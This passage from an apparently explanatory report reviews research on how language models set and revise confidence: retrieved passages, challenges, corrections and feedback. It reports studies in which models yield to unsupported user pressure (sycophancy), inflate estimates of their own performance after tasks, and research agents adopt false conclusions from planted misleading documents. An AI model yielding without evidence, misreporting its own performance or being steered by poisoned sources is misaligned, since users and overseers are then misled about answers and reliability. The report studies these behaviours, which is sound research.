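| Web search with instructions | 25.7% | 44.2% |
| Full documents | 23.4% | 50.7% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12.1% | 25.1% |

The instructions describe almost exactly what the judge checks for, so we should expect some improvement on this score. But they helped Luna little until it had the full documents, which suggests that it needed that text to follow the instructions.

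Some of the improved conclusions still had substance. In a report on training medical models across hospitals, Luna kept its recommendation to combine several safeguards but added that the documents didn't show this would remove the technical or legal barriers. Its score went from 3 to 1.

The evidence that SmoothScore collects can also improve a report. When models revised reports using this evidence, scores on an expert-written checklist rose by 4.4 points for Luna and 12.0 for Sonnet 5. Full documents produced similar gains but were five to ten times as long as the evidence. Revising without new material raised scores by about one point or less.

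### Mentions of authority without links

Ordinary chatbot answers often mention sources without providing them. "According to the agency's official notice, applications close Friday" sounds well supported, but readers can't check the claim unless they can open the notice. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) studied how common this is in 489,283 pairs of a chatbot's answer and the user's next message, taken from two public collections of real conversations, ShareChat and WildChat.

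In 368,644 of the pairs, the answer contained something checkable and the user's reply engaged with it. Of these answers, 31.9% invoked research, experts, reports or some other outside authority, and 1.33% contained a web address. The two features were almost uncorrelated. Without a link, a reader can't tell whether "research shows" refers to one small trial or dozens of large ones.

The 31.9% probably includes answers that the detector flagged wrongly. It searched for word patterns, and a reviewer who checked about 20 of the flagged answers agreed with the flag in 67% of them. Applying that rate lowers the figure to about 21%, and the ratio of authority language to links from 24:1 to 16:1. Twenty cases are too few for a precise correction, and nobody measured how many mentions of authority the detector missed.

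The 1.33% figure probably understates what users saw. The exported records for ChatGPT and Gemini have no separate field for sources, and only 0.5% of Perplexity's answers contain a web address, although Perplexity is a search service that promises cited answers. ShareChat's conversations run from April 2023 to October 2025 and WildChat's stop in July 2025, so they don't show how often current chatbots provide links. The study is good evidence that authority language and links should be measured separately, but much weaker evidence about the size of the gap today.

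Users asked for support or disputed the answer in 28.7% of the pairs. They did so slightly more often when the answer invoked authority, even after Biswas and Lin adjusted for topic, length and model. That doesn't show that the wording caused the questions, but it gives no sign that invoking authority stopped people from asking.

### Confidence with misleading and irrelevant passages

A system that retrieves passages before answering must decide how much each one should affect its confidence. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, divide retrieved passages into four kinds. The table uses made-up examples for a question about when a bridge opened. The right answer is 1932.

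| Kind of passage | Example |
|---|---|
| Gold: supports the right answer | The bridge opened in 1932. |
| Counterfactual: supports a wrong answer | The bridge opened in 1937. |
| Relevant: on the topic but doesn't answer the question | The bridge carries eight lanes of traffic. |
| Irrelevant: unrelated to the question | Most penguins lay two eggs. |

The researchers gave two open models with 8 billion parameters a gold passage alone, and then the same passage with two others that were both counterfactual, both relevant or both irrelevant. Counterfactual passages damaged calibration most, because the models' average stated confidence stayed about the same even though their sources contradicted each other. Adding relevant or irrelevant passages raised average confidence. In the bridge example, adding two passages about penguins would tend to make a model more confident about the date.

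Larger systems can be misled too. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, found that research agents, including Gemini Deep Research, sometimes adopted false conclusions from misleading documents. The rate depended on how authoritative the source seemed and how it presented the material. Adding more misleading documents after the first made little difference.

Searching can raise a model's confidence in wrong answers even without planted passages. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) compared a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without tools, using questions it got wrong in every condition. On factual questions, its average confidence was 88% without search, 90% with search and 95% after training to use search. On a set of mathematics problems, its average confidence fell from 97% without running code to 91% with code and 89% after training to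 use code.

They suggest that a program can crash, which shows the model that something is wrong, while a search nearly always returns something. This is plausible, but they tested search on factual questions and code on mathematics, so the subject matter may account for part of the difference.

Liu and colleagues propose three rules for how a model should set its confidence when given retrieved passages. It should ignore irrelevant passages. If no passage helps, it should answer from memory. If passages contradict each other, it should also answer from memory, with the confidence it would have had without them.

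To teach these rules, the researchers had each model answer questions from HotpotQA several times. The model first judged whether each passage could answer the question and whether the passages agreed with one another, then gave an answer and a confidence. From the responses in which the model judged the passages correctly and applied the rules, the researchers chose those whose confidence best matched the outcome, and fine-tuned the model on about 2,000 of them. The table averages the results for four models over four question sets.

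| | Expected calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.405 | 0.66 |
| Rules in the prompt | 0.350 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on answers and confidence only | 0.406 | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning with passage judgments (NOVA) | 0.296 | 0.73 |

The gain seems to come from learning to judge the passages, since training on the answers and confidence figures alone did not improve average calibration. The benefit carried over to passages from a real search system, where the error fell from 0.49 to 0.30. Still, an error of 0.30 is large, and all four models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

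The rule for contradictory passages is questionable because it makes the model rely on its memory even when one of the passages is correct and newer than its training data. A careful person would compare the sources, and a reader would want to know that they disagree.

Xuan and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead, and found a problem with the combined reward for correctness and honest confidence that Damani and colleagues had introduced. With that reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on one set of factual questions was 22.3%, compared with 43.1% with the ordinary reward. A right answer at 0% confidence earns nothing under the combined reward, the same as a wrong answer at 0%, so a model that has become unsure of everything has little reason to find the right answer. Their replacement, for a stated confidence q, is

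reward = 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²) for a right answer, and −β₂q² for a wrong one

With this reward, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If both weights equal β, the reward equals (1 + β)y − β(q − y)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the combined reward with more weight on being right, so honest reporting still earns the most. Accuracy recovered to 45.5%, and calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.53 under the ordinary reward.

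### Longer reasoning and search

Judging how well established a scientific statement is requires knowing the evidence behind it. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) tested whether language models could do this with 300 statements from the IPCC's climate reports. They removed the confidence label that IPCC authors had given each statement and asked the models to choose between low, medium, high and very high confidence. This measures whether models agree with experts about the evidence, not whether a model's confidence matches its own accuracy.

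Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right label 48.7% of the time without search. Three people without expertise in climate science got 36.2%. A statement's wording is a clue to its label, so part of the task may be easier than it looks. OpenAI's o3 wrote a short program that looked for words such as "suggest" and "very likely", and the program alone got 40.7%.

Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 41.7% with no reasoning, 45.0% with up to 192 tokens, 35.7% with 768, and 41.7% with the maximum of 24,576. With only 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of five or six points, so the small early gain could be chance. The model also tended to overstate the experts' confidence more as its reasoning grew from nothing to a few hundred tokens. On a second set of 1,053 substances and other exposures that experts had classified by cancer risk, accuracy fell from 66.9% to about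 62% when the model reasoned. The title's claim that extra reasoning impairs calibration is fair for short and medium reasoning by this one model, but on the climate statements the model was as accurate with the longest reasoning as with none.

Search made a much larger difference, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 48.7% to 89.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues conclude that poor access to evidence limits models more than poor reasoning does.

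The IPCC's reports are public, and each of these statements appears in them with its confidence label in parentheses at the end. A simpler explanation is that a model that searched for the statement could have found the label and copied it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) calls this explicit answer leakage and distinguishes it from finding only the passage on which a question was based. Lacombe and colleagues discuss whether the models had seen the reports in training, but they didn't test whether search had returned the labels.

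Looking up the official label is the right way to find out how confident climate scientists are, but it doesn't show that a model can read a set of studies and judge how strong they are. Blocking the IPCC's reports and copies of them from the search results would show how much of the 41-point gain remains.

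## How far confidence should fall after an error

How far a model's confidence in an answer should fall depends on how much evidence it has received against that answer. A user may challenge the answer without giving a reason, for example by writing "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Someone may also demonstrate an error with a document or calculation that contradicts the answer, or the model may find an error while checking its work.

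Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, distinguish pressure messages, which express disagreement without new information, from evidence messages, which supply information relevant to the question. The distinction is useful but not quite sharp, because disagreement is itself information. In their experiment, the pressure message also named a wrong answer that the user supposedly believed. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, count a user's opinion as evidence, whose weight can be calculated using probability theory.

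### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A claim with a probability of 90% has odds of 0.9/0.1, or 9. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) gives a version of Bayes' rule that uses odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if the claim is true than if it is false. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds converts them back to a probability.

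Suppose a model is 90% confident in an answer and the user challenges it. If users challenge right and wrong answers equally often, the likelihood ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 90%. If a challenge is twice as likely when the answer is wrong, the ratio is 1/2, so the odds should fall from 9:1 to 4.5:1 and confidence to 82%. If the user instead supplies a document that is twenty times as likely to turn up when the answer is wrong, the odds should fall from 9:1 to 0.45:1 and confidence to 31%.

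| Confidence before | After a challenge equally likely either way | After a challenge twice as likely if wrong | After a document twenty times as likely if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 43% | 7% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 31% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 83% |

An overconfident model will respond too weakly to good evidence against its answer, even if it applies the rule perfectly, because its starting confidence is too high. Suppose a model states 99% confidence in a kind of answer that is right only 70% of the time. After seeing the document, it would still be 83% confident, when it should be at about 10%.

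### What a challenge is worth

*Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) provides data for a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio. The study used real WildChat conversations in which the assistant had challenged or endorsed a position the user stated. Language models judged whether the assistant was correct and whether the user's next message pushed back.

When the assistant challenged users, those who replied pushed back 19.3% of the time if it was right and 23.8% if it was wrong. After an endorsement, the rates were 7.2% and 12.2%. When another model judged correctness for 144 of the challenges, the rates were 13.8% and 26.6%. Pushback was therefore about 1.2 to 1.9 times as likely when the assistant was wrong, so an assistant that was 90% confident it was right should lower its confidence to between 82% and 88% after pushback.

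A reply without pushback is slight evidence in the other direction. With the 19.3% and 23.8% figures, it would raise 90% to about 90.5%.

These estimates are uncertain. The two models that judged correctness agreed only moderately, and random mistakes in their labels would make pushback look less informative than it is. But Huang's definition of pushback includes messages that give reasons, so a bare "are you sure?" may be less informative. The users had also stated a position beforehand, and people with no prior opinion may challenge answers for different reasons.

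The same words can be stronger evidence from one person than from another. When GPT-6 Luna played the user in Huang's conversations, it pushed back 2.3 to 3.6 times as often when the assistant was wrong as when it was right. A challenge from this simulated user would justify lowering confidence from 90% to between 72% and 80%.

If a model knows how accurate an adviser is, it can calculate how far its confidence should fall when the adviser disagrees. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked models two-choice questions about the latitude of cities, then told them what another model had answered and how accurate that model was. An adviser with 70% accuracy should disagree with a right answer 30% of the time and with a wrong one 70% of the time. If a model is 90% confident in its answer, this adviser's disagreement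 should lower its confidence to 79%. The models in the study gave opposing advice more weight than this kind of calculation allows.

The calculation assumes that the adviser is equally accurate whether the model is right or wrong, which is doubtful because the prompt described the adviser as trained on exactly the same dataset. If the adviser is right 75% of the time when the model is right but only 25% of the time when it is wrong, the adviser's overall accuracy is still 70% on answers the model gives with 90% confidence. But it disagrees with 25% of the model's right answers and 25% of its wrong ones, so its disagreement should not change the model's confidence.

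Independence also matters when a user repeats a challenge. Likelihood ratios multiply when the observations are independent, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains. If two unrelated users each express a doubt that is twice as likely when the answer is wrong, confidence should fall from 90% to 69%. But a second message from the same user mostly shows that they haven't changed their mind. A model that halved its odds of being right after each of five such messages would fall to 22% confidence, even though it learned little after the first.

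### Errors the model finds itself

If a model reopens a web page and sees that it copied the wrong figure, it has the same evidence as if a user had pasted in the page. Rereading its own answer is a weaker check, because the model relies on much the same knowledge that produced the answer.

In the test by Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues described earlier, Gemma 3 27B rejected 32% of its wrong answers and 2% of its right ones when asked to check them. Because it was 16 times as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one, a rejection should lower confidence in an answer from 90% to 36%. Approval should raise confidence only from 90% to 93%, because the model also approved most of its wrong answers. These averages may not hold for answers that start at 90%, since a model is probably less likely to reject an error it is confident about.

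Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested this limit by planting errors in answers, such as a reversed cause and effect or a missing condition in a database command. When asked to improve the answers without feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors and Qwen3-8B fixed 42.7%. With feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 95.6% and Qwen3-8B fixed 77.9%.

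The researchers then had Gemini choose between corrected and uncorrected versions of Qwen's answers. It picked the corrected version 87.7% of the time for errors it had fixed alone, but 72.2% of the time for errors it had needed feedback to fix. A self-check therefore seems less reliable on errors that a model needs feedback to fix.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues wrote three kinds of feedback, in which they gave the fix, named the problem, or only said the answer was wrong. The last kind is just a challenge. If a user names the problem, however, the model can check for it, and the result may be much stronger evidence than the user's word.

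### Evidence against a claim and evidence against its grounds

In *Defeasible Reasoning*, the philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of information that can defeat an argument. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the argument doesn't support its conclusion, even if the conclusion is true.

In Pollock's example, someone has seen many white swans and concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, tells them that some swans aren't white, which rebuts the conclusion. Then Simon, whom they trust, tells them that Herbert is incompetent. Simon's statement undercuts Herbert's testimony, but it isn't evidence that all swans are white, because an incompetent ornithologist can still be right.

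*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) uses the same distinction in an AI debate system. It lists counter-evidence and counterexamples as rebutting moves. Its undercutting moves include pointing out a faulty step, circular reasoning or a conclusion broader than the evidence supports.

In the earlier museum example, a chatbot used the museum's website to infer that the museum would be closed on Monday 30 March. If a museum employee says on the phone that it will be open, that rebuts the conclusion. If it turns out that the chatbot read the website of another museum with the same name, that undercuts the conclusion.

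After an undercutting defeater, confidence should return to what it would have been without the lost support. If the chatbot would have given a 30% chance of closure before reading any website, it should go back to 30%. In Bayes' rule, the discovery about the website changes that page's likelihood ratio to 1. The employee's statement on the phone adds a new ratio below 1, so it could justify a figure much lower than 30%.

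A claim can survive the loss of one of its supports. In Pollock's account, a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) gives an example in which the rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has priority and a score of 9, while A has 7 and C has 5. If someone withdraws the statement that B has priority, B is still the right choice because it has the highest score.

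Logicians use "contraction" to mean withdrawing a statement without asserting its opposite. Withdrawing "B has priority," for example, does not mean that B is disqualified. Ten open models often failed to keep the right answer in cases like this, averaging 46.7% accuracy. Park and colleagues connect the problem to truth maintenance systems, which Doyle described in 1979. These systems track the reasons for each belief as assumptions change.

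Philosophers disagree about whether an undercutting defeater works only if the person also has a belief about what the claim is based on. Scott Sturgeon argued that it does, and Casullo (2016), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, rejects that argument. Either way, a chatbot needs a record of what its claims are based on. Without one, it can't identify which claims came from the wrong website and should be reconsidered.

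### How one error should affect other claims

Suppose a model takes several figures from a table, and there is a 5% chance that it misread the table, perhaps by using the wrong column. If it misread the table, each of its claims is right 20% of the time. Otherwise, each is right 98% of the time. Before anyone checks, the confidence in each claim should be

0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 94%

Then someone shows that one of the claims is wrong. An error has an 80% chance of appearing in a given claim if the model misread the table and a 2% chance if it didn't, so

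P(misread | one error) = (0.05 × 0.80) / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 68%

Confidence in another claim from the table should fall to

0.68 × 0.20 + 0.32 × 0.98 ≈ 45%

The evidence against the first claim also undercuts the model's other figures. It doesn't contradict them, but it gives a strong reason to doubt how the model got them.

Confidence should fall much less for claims with independent support. Suppose a separate report gives the same figure as one of the remaining claims, and such agreement is 50 times as likely if the figure is right as if it is wrong. Confidence in that claim should then start at 99.9% and fall only to 98%. The report must be independent, since one that copied its figures from the table would add little if the table were wrong.

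The next step should usually be to check a second claim from the table, because the result will strongly affect confidence in the rest.

| | Before any check | One error found | A second claim is also wrong | The second claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another claim based only on the table | 94% | 45% | 21% | 75% |
| Another claim that a separate report also supports | 99.9% | 98% | 93% | 99% |

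These figures apply when the cause of the error is unknown. If the model finds that it read the table correctly but mistyped one number, its confidence in the other claims should return to about 98%. If it finds that it used the wrong column, its confidence in them should fall to 20% until it rereads the table. Similarly, if a model wrongly inferred that prices were in dollars, it needs to check every conclusion that used that assumption, but not the dates in the same answer.

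An error should also slightly lower the model's estimate of its general reliability in the subject. A beta distribution can represent that estimate, with one parameter acting as a count of right answers and the other as a count of wrong ones. Beta(9,1) has a mean of 9/10, or 90%. One more error makes it Beta(9,2), with a mean of 9/11, or 82%. Beta(90,10) also has a mean of 90%, but one error lowers it only to 90/101, or 89%.

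The general formula, which *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses as a benchmark for people's beliefs about an AI system's accuracy, is

change = (outcome − old mean) / (old count + 1)

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A bare statement of 90% doesn't show how many past answers it is based on, so a reader can't tell from the number alone how far one error should move it.

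The update has to count correct answers as well as errors. If someone checks twenty answers and finds one error, Beta(9,1) becomes Beta(28,2), and the estimated accuracy rises from 90% to 93%. Users may point out errors without confirming correct answers, in which case a model that counted only the corrections would underestimate its accuracy.

### Confidence in the corrected answer

Finding an error lowers confidence in the original answer, but the corrected answer can deserve more confidence than the original had. Suppose a model assigns a 90% probability to a treaty having been signed in 1874, 2% to 1878, and 8% to other years. It then finds an archive record that dates the signing to 1878. Records of this kind are right 98% of the time, and their errors are spread evenly over twenty other years.

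The record has a 98% chance of giving 1878 if that is the true year, and a 0.1% chance of giving it if the true year is 1874 or any other. Multiplying these figures by the starting probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives about 95% for 1878 and 4% for 1874. A model that hedged every later statement because of its mistake would understate how well established the new date is.

The 98% has to account for the chance that the model misreads the record. If that lowers the record's reliability to 93%, confidence in 1878 should be about 84%. A recent reading error is therefore a good reason to reread the source, but not to distrust a carefully checked correction.

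### Judging an update by the support available at the time

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) that an update should be judged by the support available when the model made it. Good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, and an unsupported assertion is sometimes true. The model can't distinguish these cases when it updates, so judging it by the outcome would penalize it for lacking information it was never given.

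Suppose a model correctly lowers its confidence in many answers from 90% to 31% because of documents like the one in the first example. About three in ten of those answers will turn out to be right, but the model was still correct to lower its confidence in them. If a model lowers its confidence in an answer from 90% to 10% merely because a user asks "are you sure?", it has overreacted even if the answer was wrong.

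Ma and colleagues define unsupported yielding and rational updating partly by whether the model's answers were correct. They count a change as unsupported yielding only if the first answer was right, and as rational updating only if the first answer was wrong and evidence led the model to the right one. If a model abandons a wrong answer under pressure alone, the change counts as neither, although the reason for it is as poor as in unsupported yielding.

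Some changes of answer that would count as yielding to a challenge could be reasonable. On a question with two options, a model that is 55% confident in its answer should lower its confidence to 38% after a challenge that is twice as likely when the answer is wrong as when it is right. The other option is then more probable, so the model should switch, even if its original answer was correct.

Atwell and colleagues check whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another, which doesn't require knowing the right answer. They ask the model for its initial probability of an outcome, and for the probability of the evidence if the outcome occurs and if it doesn't. They then use Bayes' rule to calculate what its final probability should be. If a model starts at 60% and gives the evidence probabilities of 80% and 40%, its final probability should be 75%. If it states 90%, its answer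 is 15 points higher than its other probabilities imply.

Consistency is only a minimum standard, because a model can be consistent and still overreact. Suppose a model treats "are you sure?" as twenty times as likely after a wrong answer as after a right one. It would be consistent if its confidence fell from 90% to 31% each time it was asked, but that fall would be too large, because Huang's data suggest that the true ratio is far below twenty.

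### When the likelihood ratio is unknown

A chatbot rarely has the likelihood ratio for a particular message or document, and asking a model for one may not help. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports that a model asked directly for the logarithm of the ratio gave exaggerated values, often with the wrong sign. The model did better when asked to score how typical the evidence would be if the event happened and, separately, if it didn't.

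Forensic scientists have debated a similar problem. Some use likelihood ratios to report the strength of evidence such as fingerprints or glass fragments. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (Lund and Iyer, 2017) argues that the ratio is personal because it depends on which scenarios and statistical models an expert considers. The paper recommends showing the range of ratios that reasonable models allow.

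In *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"*, Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018) reply that there is no "true" ratio to be uncertain about and that nobody expects jurors to adopt an expert's figure without question. But they agree that experts should test how much their assumptions affect the result. They also argue that the ratio's order of magnitude matters more than its decimals, and that even an opinion without numbers should rest on how probable the evidence is under each competing claim.

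A chatbot can often decide how far to lower its confidence using only upper and lower bounds on how much more likely the new evidence is if its answer is wrong than if it is right. Suppose its confidence starts at 90%. If a challenge is one to three times as likely when the answer is wrong, confidence should end up between 75% and 90%. If a document is ten to a hundred times as likely when the answer is wrong, confidence should end up between 8% and 47%. These ranges don't overlap, so a model that responds to the challenge and the document in the same way is making a mistake, whatever the exact ratios are within those bounds.

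Bounds are less helpful for a source of unknown quality. An anonymous web page might be uninformative or as informative as the document in the first example, so confidence could be anywhere from 31% to 90%. The model should then tell the user that the answer depends on whether the page is reliable, and look for another source. Developers can estimate the ratio for common events, such as a user's doubt, from large collections of conversations, but not for a page nobody has seen before.

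## What models do after a correction or a challenge

When challenged, language models sometimes keep an answer that the evidence no longer supports and sometimes give up a good answer too easily. The same model can do both, depending on what else is in the conversation.

### Showing or hiding the first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), who ran the city latitude questions described in the previous section, also separated the two mistakes. They recorded a model's answer and confidence, then asked again with or without that answer in the prompt. This was possible because a language model has only the text in its prompt, whereas a person would usually remember their first answer.

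The main model tested was Gemma 3 12B. It first chose between two latitudes for a city. In a second turn, it was given the same question, with its first answer either shown or replaced by "xx", and an answer attributed to another model. This adviser's answer agreed with Gemma's, disagreed with it, or was also replaced by "xx". The prompt also stated the adviser's accuracy, from 50% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. The adviser was not a real model, so the researchers could set its answers and accuracy. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions under all 36 combinations.

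Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was shown and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the adviser disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. When its answer was shown, Gemma switched only if the adviser disagreed. When its answer was hidden and it received no advice, it switched about 12% of the time because of random sampling and small differences between the prompts.

The researchers then used Bayes' rule to calculate how confident Gemma should have been in its first answer, given its starting confidence and the adviser's accuracy. The table shows how many percentage points its final confidence was above or below that figure.

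| | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | +21 |
| Adviser agrees | +5 | +9 |
| Adviser disagrees | −30 | +9 |

Seeing its own answer made Gemma 21 points too confident, although the answer gave it no new information. When the answer was hidden, disagreement changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as it should under Bayes' rule, and agreement about 1.1 times as much. In the previous section's example, where disagreement should lower confidence from 90% to 79%, a drop 2.58 times as large would lower it to 63%.

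A chatbot's earlier answers normally stay in the conversation, so the right-hand column is closer to ordinary use. In that column, the two errors largely offset each other. After the researchers subtracted the boost from seeing its own answer, Gemma still gave disagreement about twice the weight it deserved. With the boost included, it ended up somewhat too confident in that answer.

The 2.58 figure comes from ratios for single questions, which can become very large when Bayes' rule calls for only a tiny change. Gemma's switching points are easier to interpret. On a two-option question, a model should switch only if its confidence is below the accuracy of the adviser who disagrees. The table shows the confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time when its answer was hidden.

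| Adviser's stated accuracy | Should switch below | Gemma usually switched below |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The first row is the most surprising because the prompt stated that 50% accuracy was random chance. An adviser who is guessing provides no information, yet Gemma usually adopted the adviser's answer when its own confidence was below 77%.

Kumaran and colleagues also investigated why seeing an answer made Gemma keep it. Copying explains at most part of the effect. In an easy task, picking the even number out of two, they replaced Gemma's answer with the wrong one, and Gemma changed it 74.5% of the time. Gemma changed its own right answers only 8.8% of the time, so its choice still depended on the question. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model of similar size, the effect disappeared. Gemma then changed the answer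 in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview also kept their answers more often when they could see them. A small DeepSeek model never followed the advice, so the researchers couldn't analyze it further. All these models are now old. The confidence figures are rescaled token probabilities, so they don't show how far a stated "90% sure" would have fallen.

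### Estimates after a finished task

People can also revise their opinion of their own performance without any advice, because a task turned out to be harder than they expected. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, compared people with chatbots in three tasks of this kind:

- In the sketch task, participants guessed what 20 quick drawings showed.
- In the trivia task, they judged whether 22 quantities were above or below a given number, such as how many baseball players hit exactly one home run in the 2024 season.
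- In the university task, they answered 30 questions about an unnamed university, such as which of two sports teams had better grades.

Participants first did a few practice items with feedback and predicted how many of the main items they would get right. They then did the main items without feedback and estimated how many they had got right. Between 110 and 164 people did each task, and each chatbot did the sketches 30 times and each quiz 100 times. The table gives the average prediction, the average estimate afterward and, in parentheses, the true number. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4 for the sketches and GPT-4o for the quizzes.

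| | Sketches (of 20) | Trivia (of 22) | University (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 13.1 → 12.9 (12.4) | 11.2 → 9.7 (11.5) | 18.0 → 16.7 (15.5) |
| ChatGPT | 13.2 → 16.1 (12.5) | 17.1 → 17.2 (13.8) | 22.7 → 22.9 (16.3) |
| Gemini Flash 1.5 or 2.0 | 10.0 → 14.4 (0.9) | 14.8 → 16.5 (9.8) | 17.8 → 20.2 (16.7) |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 | – | 14.1 → 15.1 (16.2) | 18.9 → 20.3 (19.3) |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | – | 14.8 → 13.7 (13.2) | 18.0 → 17.5 (14.1) |

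People lowered their estimates every time, while the chatbots raised theirs in eight of ten cases. Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in twenty, then estimated that it had identified 14. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* quotes Cash as saying that the models "tended, if anything, to get more overconfident".

That description fits Gemini best. ChatGPT's estimates hardly changed in either quiz. Claude Haiku lowered its estimate in both and came closer to the truth each time. Claude Sonnet's estimate for trivia also improved when it went up, because its prediction had been too low.

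The people also did less well than the headline result suggests, because their estimates became clearly more accurate only for the sketches. The improvement on the university questions could be due to chance, and after the trivia quiz they thought they had got fewer right than random guessing would give. They seem to have learned that the questions felt hard, but not how many they got wrong.

Cash and colleagues suggest that models lack the experience of difficulty, such as struggling to remember a fact, that people use to judge how well they did. Some of the results may have a simpler explanation, which is that the chatbots had just stated a confidence in each answer, and an estimate based on those figures would include any overconfidence. Nobody had told the chatbots that any of their answers in the main round were wrong, so the study tests whether a model notices that it did poorly, not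 how it responds to a correction.

Newer models revised their estimates in the right direction when they could see the results of their actions. In *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each controlled an agent through 100 household tasks in simulated rooms. Before each task, the model forecast which of the task's requirements it would meet, and afterward it judged which ones it had met. All eight models' judgments were more accurate than their forecasts. Their calibration error also fell, from 0.34 to 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 0.49 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They still generally overestimated how much they had completed.

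### Feedback that an answer is wrong

Explicit feedback gives a model more information than its own impression of a task, but it doesn't always lead to better judgments. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could remember who had said what in a conversation. This matters for corrections because a model that wrongly attributes its own earlier claim to the user may treat its error as information from the user.

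Six open models with at least 12 billion parameters worked through a list of word pairs. For half the pairs, the prompt supplied both words, and for the other half, the model made up the second word. Later the model had to say whether each second word came from the prompt or from itself, and rate its confidence from 1 to 6. In some sessions, it was told after each judgment whether it was right.

Without feedback, the models correctly attributed 76% of the user's words and 38% of their own, because they attributed words to the user too often. With feedback, they correctly attributed 57% of each. The test had equal numbers of both, so overall accuracy stayed at about 57%. Feedback changed how often the models gave each answer but did not make them better at the task. Gemma 3 12B overcorrected so far that it tended to attribute the user's words to itself and its own words to the user.

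Feedback also lowered the models' confidence, reducing the odds of a higher rating by about 14%, with larger falls for the models' own words and in longer sessions. Within a session, confidence in right and wrong judgments differed by an average of only 0.001 points on the six-point scale, although this average combines two small effects in opposite directions. In most models, confidence also predicted which judgments were right less well once there was feedback. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception for words supplied by the user.

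A general fall in confidence like this doesn't help a reader find the mistakes. After several corrections, a model may sound more hesitant only because it has received them.

Detailed feedback about a particular answer should be more useful. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten attempts at each question. The models included Llama 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended reasoning. After each wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini explained the mistake. It had the right answer and, for some question sets, a full solution, but a program removed the final answer from its explanation.

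Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four attempts, then leveled off below what the feedback should have made possible. On AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, even the best models ended up 15% to 25% below that level. On multiple-choice questions, models often returned to the same one or two options after learning that these were wrong. Neither the models' confidence, the complexity of the reasoning, nor the familiarity of the facts explained the problem.

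The quality of the feedback still made a large difference. With explanations, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the AIME problems, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. A model can therefore accept that it made a mistake and still fail to find the right answer. In such cases, its confidence in the first answer may have fallen appropriately, but a score based only on final answers wouldn't show it.

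### Changed answers with the same confidence

When challenged, a model can change its answer while the confidence it reports stays almost the same. *Geometric Parrots* (Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues, 2026) showed this in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. A program drew diagrams of things such as gears, stacked blocks and mazes, and calculated the right answers from the data used to draw them.

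In one experiment, the researchers showed the model each question again with its earlier answer and added a challenge. In some challenges they asserted a different answer, with or without a reason, and in others they only asked whether the model was sure. They asserted a wrong answer when the model had been right and the right answer when it had been wrong.

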